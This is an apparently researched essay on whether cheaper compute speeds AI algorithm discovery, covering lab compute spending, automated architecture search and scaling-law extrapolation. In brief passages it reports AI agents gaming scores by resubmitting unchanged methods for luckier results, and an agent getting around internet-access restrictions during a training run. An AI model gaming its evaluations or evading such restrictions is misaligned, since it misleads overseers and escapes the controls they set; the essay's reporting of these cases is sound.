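A lack of computing power explains much of the delay, though Hooker attributes most of it to unsuitable hardware. Training AlexNet would have taken about 15,000 years on a 1-MIPS machine and nearly 30 years on a 500-MIPS machine from 1998, even if those machines had suited the work perfectly. The small datasets of the time would also have held neural networks back.

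Hooker's warning about the future is harder to dismiss. If chip designers concentrate on the calculations that today's networks use, the price will fall mostly for those calculations, whereas Sutton treats all computing as getting cheaper together. Hooker reports that a new chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and pays for itself only if customers use it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for methods that already have a market.

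Hooker's modern example is capsule networks. Their inventors wanted to fix weaknesses in convolutional networks, such as trouble recognising rotated objects. The new design ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but its speed dropped sharply on graphics chips and Google's AI chips. Hooker admits that nobody can say whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware, and capsule networks may simply be a worse design. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, an alternative way of generating text that may lose out because manufacturers have tuned their chips for Transformers.

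An unfamiliar algorithm is expensive to test because its first code runs slowly, and unsuitable chips raise the cost further. Researchers may also blame the algorithm for a poor result caused by the chip. If the missing algorithm is as different from today's networks as Byrnes thinks, the cost of searching for it will fall more slowly than the price of standard AI computing.

### Where laboratories spend their compute

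AI companies now have far more compute than researchers had in Moravec's time, but Denain and Wu estimate that most of it doesn't go into the models the companies release. Their figures for OpenAI come from reports in The Information and The New York Times about its expected spending in 2024. According to Epoch AI, these reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models, and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which brings research spending to $2 billion and total research and development spending to $5 billion.

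Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs. The largest by far was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimated used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, most of the roughly $480 million that makes up the 9.6%. If the research cost were spread over three years instead of two, the share would fall to about 8%.

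Denain and Wu had firmer spending figures for the two Chinese companies, because MiniMax and Z.ai published them when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million over the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu matched each total to the models released in a period starting one quarter later, since companies pay for training months before a release. They then estimated the cost of each model's FLOP with the usual formula, trying many plausible combinations of rent and chip efficiency.

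One product has a large effect on the result for MiniMax. The company didn't disclose how much compute it used to train its video generator Hailuo 02, so Denain and Wu estimated that the training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs drops from 22.6% to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's 12.3%. (That is too low, since the total still includes the research spending on Hailuo.)

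| Company | Research compute spending | Final runs | Everything else | Everything else, in multiples of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | $4.5 billion | 9.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | $27 million | $189 million | 7.1 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | $109 million | 3.4 |

Only part of "everything else" pays for experiments, because that category includes generated training data and unreleased models. A dollar spent on experiments also buys less arithmetic than a dollar spent on final runs, because jobs crash, researchers stop to find bugs, and chips sit idle between tests. OpenAI has not said how it separates "training" from "research".

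Even so, $4.5 billion would pay for more than 3,000 brain-scale runs of 10^24 FLOP, at $2 an hour and 40% of peak speed. For the reasons above, OpenAI could have afforded far fewer in 2024, but probably still hundreds at least. On the central estimate of the brain's computing power, brain-scale runs were therefore already cheap for the largest buyer. OpenAI presumably spent most of the money on improving the kinds of model it sells, so its record doesn't show what a determined search for a different algorithm would find.

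### Groups with less compute

In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, one of the largest convolutional networks made up to that time, on $1,000 worth of graphics cards. GPT-4.5's final training run used several hundred million times as much arithmetic. The largest runs grew much faster than computing prices fell, so a frontier-scale experiment is now far beyond a university's means.

Small experiments remain affordable. One of Tencent's 1.2-billion-parameter runs would cost about $350 if its eight chips rented at October 2026 H100 prices. A university group with $100,000 could run nearly 300 of them, but the same money would cover only about a twentieth of one brain-scale run. A trial a tenth the size of GPT-4.5's final run would cost around $39 million. MiniMax's entire research computing budget for a year would have covered fewer than four such trials.

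Chinese companies face a further handicap. Denain and Wu assume that MiniMax and Z.ai trained on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export limits. It has the same peak speed as the H100, but slower memory and links between chips. They therefore assume that the companies achieved only 15% to 35% of that peak in most of their training. At 25%, a run costs 1.6 times as much as at 40%. The efficiency range is assumed rather than measured, but it illustrates how export rules can make every experiment more expensive, even for a company with enough chips.

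A company that is behind can save money by learning from the leaders. It can read their papers, pursue something because they have shown it is possible, or use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should need fewer experiments and so devote a larger share of their compute to final training runs. MiniMax's share fits that prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

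Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, had a much larger sample, 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, using this equation:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + release period + developer + remainder

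The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. All else equal, ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The release-period term captures how efficiently the whole field turns compute into performance, the developer term captures how efficiently one company does, and the remainder covers whatever is specific to a single model.

Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance in the first part of the period and 88% in the last part. The compute used for the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold, while progress shared by the whole field was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without access to growing amounts of compute will probably fall behind at the frontier.

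Further down, methods matter more. Among ten major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on the exam fell 50-fold, and it fell nearly 8,000-fold when the sample included smaller developers. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, gives similar examples from a later essay by Hooker, such as Llama-3 8B outperforming Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. (Parameters are only part of the bill, because a small model trained on more text can use as much compute as a bigger one.)

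Having less compute did not reliably make developers more efficient, either. Mertens and colleagues found that companies making smaller models seemed to get more from each FLOP, but the pattern was too weak to rule out chance. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a reputation for cheap training, was only 2.3 times as efficient as the typical small developer, while Microsoft was 60 times as efficient. The difference may partly reflect help from larger models. The study counts only the compute used to train each model itself, so a small model that learned from a large one looks very efficient because the large one's training isn't counted.

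Because the study omits the experiments that each company ran before the final training run, it also provides limited evidence about trial and error. If a better recipe made a model five times as efficient, the equation attributes the gain to the developer or the field, even if finding that recipe took thousands of chips. The results are good evidence that bigger final runs produce better models, but they don't show how much faster researchers would discover better methods if experiments were cheaper.

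### Pauses in 2026

Safety concerns, as well as money and chips, limited experiments in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks over such concerns, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in late August that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during a training run, OpenAI stopped other training of its most capable models, along with tests and work in which the models used software tools.

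## What automated search finds when it can run more experiments

A program can take over the work of thinking up experiments, which cheaper chips don't reduce. Every automated search has four parts: a space of possible designs, a way to propose one, a test that scores it, and a rule for which designs to keep. For Karpathy's agent, the space is everything it can write into the training code, and the test is the loss after five minutes of training.

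How much extra trials help depends on how the program uses earlier results. An independent search draws each design without regard to the others and keeps the best one at the end, while a cumulative search makes each new design by changing an earlier one that performed well.

### Independent trials

Suppose the quality of designs follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The expected quality of the best of n independent designs, in standard deviations above the average, is

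E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of designs that are worse than x. The best design is about 2.5 standard deviations above average for n = 100, 3.9 for n = 10,000 and 4.9 for n = 1,000,000. So the first hundredfold increase in trials adds about 1.3 standard deviations, and the next adds about 1.0. If price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, a laboratory with a fixed budget would wait more than eleven years for each hundredfold increase.

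A normal distribution is a reasonable guess for small adjustments to a design that already works, but the argument from cheap computing concerns a rare design that is far better than all the others. If one design in 100,000 is the missing algorithm and the test can recognise it, 100 random trials have a 0.1% chance of finding it, 10,000 have about a 10% chance, and a million are almost certain to succeed. But nobody knows how rare the right design is. If it is one in 10^15, a million random trials have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it.

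### Building on earlier winners

A cumulative search, which builds on the best design found so far, can gain much more from the same number of trials. Suppose a program runs 10,000 trials in 100 rounds, trying 100 changes to the current best design in each round. If the average change makes no difference, the best change in each round gains 2.5 standard deviations, and the gains add up to 250. Real searches do worse because most changes do harm. If the average change lowers quality by two standard deviations, each round gains only 0.5, for a total of 50. Good changes also become harder to find as the design improves.

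The rounds have to happen one after another, so this kind of search has the serial bottleneck that Sandberg suspected in human research. With 100 times as many chips, the program could try 10,000 changes in each round instead of 100. If the average change makes no difference, this would raise the gain per round from 2.5 to 3.9, so progress would be only about 50% faster. The program could do better by combining several successful changes from the same round, as long as their effects add up.

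### False winners

Scores are noisy, so a search also keeps some changes that scored well by luck. If a program tries 1,000 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of looking good, it will keep about 50.

A real search also contains some useful changes. At the success rate of Karpathy's agent (20 in 700), about 29 of 1,000 changes would help. If the test catches 80% of those, it passes about 23 real improvements along with 49 useless changes, so two-thirds of the changes that pass are useless. Repeating the test on those 72 changes, from new random starting values, would leave about 18 real improvements and two or three false ones. This adds only 7% to the number of runs, so a careful laboratory can filter out most of the lucky results.

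Noise also inflates the top design's score. If noise varies as much as true quality does, the top scorer among 10,000 independent designs will score about 5.4 standard deviations above average, but only half of that reflects true quality. The remaining 2.7 is barely higher than what 100 noise-free trials would find. A laboratory with noisy tests may therefore gain more from making them accurate than from running more of them.

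### Neural architecture search

Google ran the first very large searches for new network designs. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller wrote each design as a string of choices, such as the height, width and number of filters in each layer. A program built each design, trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and measured its accuracy on pictures it had not trained on. That accuracy was the controller's reward, so the controller learned to propose better designs.

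The controller tried 12,800 designs, with up to 800 training at the same time on 800 graphics chips. After the researchers widened the layers of the best design, it mislabelled 3.65% of the test pictures. A comparable network designed by people mislabelled 3.74% and ran slightly slower. Another human design had already reached 3.46%, with a type of layer that the search did not use.

The gain was larger for language. Zoph and Le searched for a better recurrent cell, the unit that language networks of the time applied to each word in turn. They measured perplexity, which is how unsure a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The best earlier network had a perplexity of 66.0 on a standard collection of text, and the new cell lowered this to 62.4. The search space held about 6 × 10^16 cells, and the controller could test only 15,000 of them, or one in four trillion. The search succeeded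 because good cells were fairly common in that space and the controller learned which kinds to try.

Zoph and Le's search could only find designs within its search space, however many trials it ran. Every design in that space was a recurrent cell, and the new cell shared many features with the most widely used one. A year later, another group at Google published the Transformer, which the search could not have found because it has no recurrent cell.

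*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaced the controller with a simple form of evolution. The program starts with 100 random designs. In each cycle it picks 25 at random, copies the most accurate one with one small change, trains the copy, adds it to the population and removes the oldest design. Removing the oldest instead of the worst stops the search from settling too soon on a design that did well early.

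"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" (2018) compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search as ways to design image-recognition networks automatically. Each method had five runs, and each run tested 20,000 small networks on 450 chips in about a week. Evolution improved fastest at first, reinforcement learning caught up by the end, and both beat random search. An enlarged version of the best evolved network labelled 83.9% of ImageNet test pictures correctly with its first guess, a record at the time. But each change could only reconnect two parts of the network or swap one standard operation for another, so the search produced variations on the familiar convolutional network.

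### Random search and cheaper tests

Random search did surprisingly well once it could try more network designs. Earlier studies had tried only a few random designs or had trained every one in full. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) stopped unpromising designs early and used the saved compute to try more. Their method matched the published results of ENAS, a leading search method, with 2.85% error on CIFAR-10 against ENAS's 2.89%, and a perplexity of 56.4 against 56.3. DARTS, another search method, did better with about the same amount of compute.

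A likely reason is that people had built the search space from parts they knew worked and had fixed how those parts fit together, so even a randomly chosen design was decent.

Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences and could not exactly reproduce any of them, because each lacked some of the code, random starting values or records of later tuning. Most of the papers reported only the best design's score, apparently from a single search, which is the result that luck inflates most.

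The computation needed for these searches fell quickly. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that Zoph and Le used 800 chips for three to four weeks. Later methods cut the computation needed to test designs by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In weight-sharing, for example, a program trains one set of parameters and uses it to score every design. The whole search takes about as much computation as training one network, though the scores are less reliable. Researchers achieved this reduction in about two years. Chips improving at 49% a year would have taken between 6 and 17 years to provide the same gain.

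### AlphaEvolve

Newer search programs use language models to propose changes, so they can search almost anything a programmer could write. Google DeepMind (2025) announced one of the best known, AlphaEvolve. A user gives it a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator program that scores each attempt. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and has a language model rewrite some of the better ones. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats.

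AlphaEvolve's most striking result is a method for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. VentureBeat reports that AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, and that AlphaEvolve improved the best known methods for 14 matrix problems in all. These are real discoveries, although mathematicians had defined the problems exactly and anyone could check the answers.

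The gains in AI training are smaller. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. The overall saving is small because, on those figures, the calculation takes up only about a twentieth of the training time. A better way of scheduling jobs also recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Both results are valuable to a company that spends billions on chips, but they make existing methods cheaper rather than provide a new way for models to learn.

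AlphaEvolve also requires a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using it spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out how to score attempts so that the search led to valid solutions. The search program is easier to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine test problems.

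### ASI-Arch and its straight line

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that more compute brings more discoveries. It describes ASI-Arch, a system that searches for better versions of DeltaNet, an alternative to the Transformer. DeltaNet's computation grows in proportion to the length of a text, while a Transformer's grows with the square of the length. In ASI-Arch, language models read notes on about 100 earlier papers and on the system's own past results, write the code for a new design, train it and analyse the outcome.

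ASI-Arch tested 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters each, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet and passed the system's other checks. The team retrained about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state-of-the-art. The number of such discoveries grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and the team concluded that more compute reliably leads to more discoveries.

Any search with a steady success rate, even a random one, would produce a straight line. If 6% of trials count as discoveries, twice as many trials bring twice as many discoveries, but the best design does not necessarily become twice as good. ASI-Arch's combined score for its 50 best designs rose sharply over the first 400 trials and slowed after about 900. Xu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to their scoring formula, which compresses large gains, and the underlying losses and test scores kept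 improving.

The team then trained five finalists with 1.3 billion parameters each. The best one averaged 0.97 points above DeltaNet over 14 tests, while Mamba2, a strong human-designed model, averaged 0.34 points above it. But the best finalist's lead was 1.52 points on the eight tests that had guided the search and only 0.25 on six new ones, so some of its advantage probably came from choosing designs that happened to suit the first eight. The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed more memory. DeltaNet could have learned from more text in the same training time, so the comparison favours the new designs.

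Most of ASI-Arch's ideas came from people. A language model that sorted the ideas by origin traced about half to earlier papers and classed 10% as original. Among the 105 winners, it classed under 7% as original. The winners mostly recombined two familiar parts, convolutions and gates (which control how much of a signal passes through), but rules drawn from them also improved three other families of network.

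The first round took about 10,000 chip-hours, or 5.6 per design. By the usual rule of thumb, training each design took 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP, which an H100 running at 40% of its peak would finish in about five minutes. Testing, failed runs and untuned code presumably account for much of the remaining time. Even with this overhead, the trials took little chip time because they were tiny, each using about one eight-millionth of the arithmetic in a brain-scale run.

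### Karpathy's autoresearch

Together, the changes made by Karpathy's system, autoresearch, cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level on eight H100s from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This 11% gain is more impressive than it sounds, because skilled programmers had already refined the training code for months. *Auto-research*, a blog post by adlrocha, describes one of the changes. The agent found that the programmers had missed regularisation, a standard way of discouraging extreme parameter values, for one group of parameters.

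If each of the 700 experiments took five minutes on one chip, the search used about 58 chip-hours, or $160 at October 2026 rental prices. The faster code saves 1.76 chip-hours per training run, so 33 runs save as much chip time as the search used. VentureBeat reports that 126 experiments in a shorter overnight run lowered the loss by about 3%. Both searches produced cheap, useful tuning but no new principle.

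### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has used a similar search to make models behave more safely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research and one another's results, proposed a method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the model on several safety tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged its general abilities.

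For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model's score on a safety test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

However, the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each behaviour, while people submitted about four ideas and could not revise them after seeing results. If both groups' ideas came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of four only 1.0. The agents could therefore have won without having better ideas on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of many noisy scores favours the agents, and they do not treat this as a direct contest. The result still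 supports part of the argument from cheap computing, because many inexpensive attempts beat a few by experienced people.

Sharing results also seemed to help. On sycophancy, the agents achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement when they could read one another's findings and 17.1% when they could not. A cumulative search should produce such a gap, but the researchers ran each version only once.

The agents mostly refined known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. Chen and colleagues also ran two searches that accepted only unusual proposals. The winners did at least as well on the tests that guided the search, but in separate simulated conversations one did much better than the usual method and the other did worse.

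Some agents tried to exploit noise in the scores. The researchers detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one cheating attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for the behaviour it targeted.

### Fewer trials with better proposals

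The recent searches for AI designs and training methods used far fewer trials than Google's early ones, even though computing had become much cheaper. The table compares the sizes of the searches. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the running time, except for ASI-Arch, whose developers report the total.

| Search | Designs or methods tried | Approximate chip-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
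| Zoph and Le, images | 12,800 | 400,000 to 540,000 | A tuned convolutional network |
| Real and colleagues, one search | 20,000 | 76,000 | A tuned convolutional network |
| ASI-Arch | 1,773 | 20,000 | New combinations of known parts |
| Autoresearch | 700 | 58 | Faster training of a known design |
| Anthropic's agents | 1,601 | 800 | Refined versions of known training methods |

These searches had different goals, and a chip in 2026 does much more arithmetic per hour than one did in 2016. Still, a language model that has learned from thousands of papers makes better guesses than a program that changes parts at random, so it needs fewer of them. That knowledge may also steer it towards methods people already use, which helps with tuning but perhaps hinders a search for an algorithm unlike anything in the literature.

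### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no score to improve, unlike the searches above. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate budget for graphics chips. The papers' original authors then graded its work.

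The agents handled all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Both sets of authors still rejected the resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of trying a different approach.

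Each agent finished with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. The agents needed better judgment about which experiments to run and when a negative result was strong enough to justify abandoning an idea.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, but companies have since released stronger models that might do better.

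Other developers have tested AI-written research through anonymous peer review, where a paper can also succeed by luck. The company Sakana entered three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 in a conference workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues point out that reviewing is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

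Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is answering open questions and how much is improving a known score. If most of it is improving a known score, automated search could already speed up a large part of the work. A search for Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm would be harder to automate, because researchers would first need a test on which a partly correct version scores better than a wrong one.

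## When small experiments can stand in for large ones

Researchers can rarely afford to test every idea at full size, so they test ideas on small models and extrapolate. The argument from cheap computing depends on how well this works.

### Fitting a curve to small runs

As the training compute of a language model rises, its loss falls along a fairly smooth curve. Researchers usually describe the curve with a power law:

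L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below because text is never perfectly predictable. A sets the height of the curve, and α, the scaling exponent, sets how fast the loss falls. Researchers train a series of small models of increasing size, take the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, and fit the curve to those points. They can then put a larger C into the formula to predict the loss of a run that hasn't been done yet.

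Small errors grow over a long extrapolation. Suppose a researcher fits a curve to runs of up to 10^18 FLOP and uses it to predict the loss of a brain-scale run of 10^24. If the exponent is wrong by 0.005, the predicted loss above the irreducible part will be off by about 7%. For a typical exponent of 0.093, that is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of two. The curve also can't predict a breakdown like the one Tencent's researchers encountered when training with HybridNorm at three billion parameters.

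Researchers can use small models to choose between two methods if the small models rank the methods correctly, even if they don't predict exact results. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses the term "decision accuracy" for how often small and large models agree on which of two training datasets is better. *DataDecide* (2025) describes 1,050 models built to test this, covering every combination of 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes and three random starting points. Even for the largest models, which have about a billion parameters, accuracy on some recipes varied between repeat runs with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points, so a narrow lead at either size may be due to chance.

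Some small tests mislead because of the way researchers run them. Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, criticise the common practice of training every small model with identical settings to keep the comparison fair. Companies tune the settings before a full-size run, so a data recipe that loses under shared settings might win under settings tuned for it. Wang and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate in the small runs brought their rankings of 23 data recipes much closer to those from tuned large runs.

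### When the curves cross

Better settings can't fix a test if one method is truly worse on small models and better on large ones. Two curves with the same irreducible loss but different exponents cross at

C* = (A₁ ÷ A₂)^(1 ÷ (α₁ − α₂))

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted scaling curves to the Transformer and to the LSTM, the recurrent network that most language researchers used before it. Both curves have the form loss = 1.9 + A·C^(−α), where 1.9 is the irreducible loss and C is training compute in FLOP. A is 39.7 and α is 0.067 for the LSTM, compared with 86.2 and 0.093 for the Transformer. The curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP, which an H100 can perform in a fraction of a second. The smallest runs used in the fit were far larger than this, so no realistic experiment would have favoured the LSTM.

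The crossing point is very sensitive to A. If a new method had the Transformer's exponent but an A 50% higher, its curve would not cross the LSTM's until about 5 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss of the LSTM | Loss of the new method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 4.78 | 5.29 | LSTM |
| 10^19 | 4.02 | 4.11 | LSTM |
| 10^20 | 3.71 | 3.68 | New method |
| 10^22 | 3.23 | 3.06 | New method |
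| 10^24 | 2.88 | 2.66 | New method |

Karpathy's tests each run for five minutes on one H100, which is about 10^17 FLOP. At that size the new method looks clearly worse than the LSTM, yet in a brain-scale run the LSTM would need about 45 times as much compute to match it. A researcher who tested several sizes could notice that the LSTM's lead shrinks from 0.84 at 10^16 FLOP to 0.27 at 10^18. An automated search that judges each change by a single small test would reject the new method.

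Real crossings, where the better method at small scale becomes the worse one at large scale, are harder to identify. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper reporting that filtering low-quality text out of the training data helps small runs but hurts sufficiently large ones. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares model designs from different years, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. The NeoX design beat GPT-2's on test questions at every budget except the largest, where it did worse. But NeoX still had the lower loss on one collection of text, so Patel and Han suspect that noise in the test questions produced the reversal.

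The best-known extrapolation error was about how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into a bigger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of his models.

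By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues give, Kaplan's rule calls for 1.4 billion parameters at 10^20 FLOP and Chinchilla's for about 650 million, only about a twofold difference. For a brain-scale run, Kaplan's rule calls for 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens, and Chinchilla's for 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. A developer following Kaplan's rule would need about 18 times as much compute as one following Chinchilla's to get the same result. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction took two years because the error made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

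### The compute behind innovations in open models

We can also judge how large an informative experiment must be by looking at the experiments behind methods that succeeded. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a study for MIRI, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations in pre-training (the main stage of training, on huge amounts of text) used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. For each innovation, he found the original paper and estimated the total compute used to train all the models in it. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips.

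Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a way of dividing a training run among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s. The other innovations varied widely in how much training compute they needed. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, or 1/25,000 of a brain-scale run. Those for FlashAttention, a faster way of doing one of the Transformer's main calculations, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

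Excluding the nine innovations that needed almost no compute, the FLOP used to develop an innovation rose 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used rose 2.1-fold a year. Barnett estimates that price-performance improved 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of developing an innovation nearly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, which is also the central estimate for a brain-scale run.

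Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible if governments had limited researchers' compute. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have blocked about half, and so would a limit of eight H100s. The hardware limit wouldn't have blocked the Transformer, whose inventors used one machine about a hundredth as fast as eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, especially since researchers could adapt by running smaller experiments or using their chips for longer.

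These figures leave out most failed attempts, which published papers seldom report, and later tests of whether an innovation still worked in larger models. Barnett also had no data on the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Experiments may have grown because researchers had more chips to use, not because informative experiments had to be bigger. The figures also give all 36 innovations equal weight, although a few may have produced most of the gains.

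### Gains that grow with scale

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms accounted for this reduction. They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern part at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

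The largest gain from any single part was 1.87-fold, from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. A better rule for adjusting parameters gave 1.67-fold and a better way of marking word positions gave 1.44-fold, while changing the learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference. Replacing four modern parts at once made a 1.33-fold difference, much less than the 3.55-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the modern parts work especially well together, so putting one old part into a modern network does unusual damage. A search that measures changes one at a time may therefore overestimate their combined effect.

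The team next trained LSTMs and Transformers ranging from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of typical 2017 runs gives an advantage of about 77-fold. An old-style Transformer, without the main post-2017 improvements, had almost the same scaling exponent as a modern one, so those improvements do not seem to become more valuable with scale.

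Finally, they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Kaplan to Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

These gains multiply, so Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, which add. The logarithm of 352 × 3.7 is 88% of the logarithm of 3,360, so by this measure two changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining 12% still matters, because without it a developer would need 2.6 times as much compute.

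The estimate rests on the same kind of extrapolation that misled Kaplan. The largest training run used roughly 10^17 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the runs the team drew conclusions about. A 25% error in either direction in the measured gap between the two exponents could put the total gain anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even if the curves still match the results at 10^16 FLOP. Across that range, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two architectures.

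### More runs or larger runs

If a method's advantage grows with compute, measured algorithmic progress can continue for years after the method is discovered. Byrnes gives the example of researchers who switch to the Transformer in 2018 and then invent nothing more. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold as models get bigger, a study that compares each year's models with the LSTM will show a tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025, even though the extra gain comes entirely from larger runs.

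A field that ran many more small experiments but never built larger models would have missed most of that progress. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from better algorithms at only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain from ten years of Moore's law. Forethought makes a similar comparison for 2017 to 2025, using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study. Algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient with historical compute growth, but only 155 times more efficient with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from switching to the Transformer.

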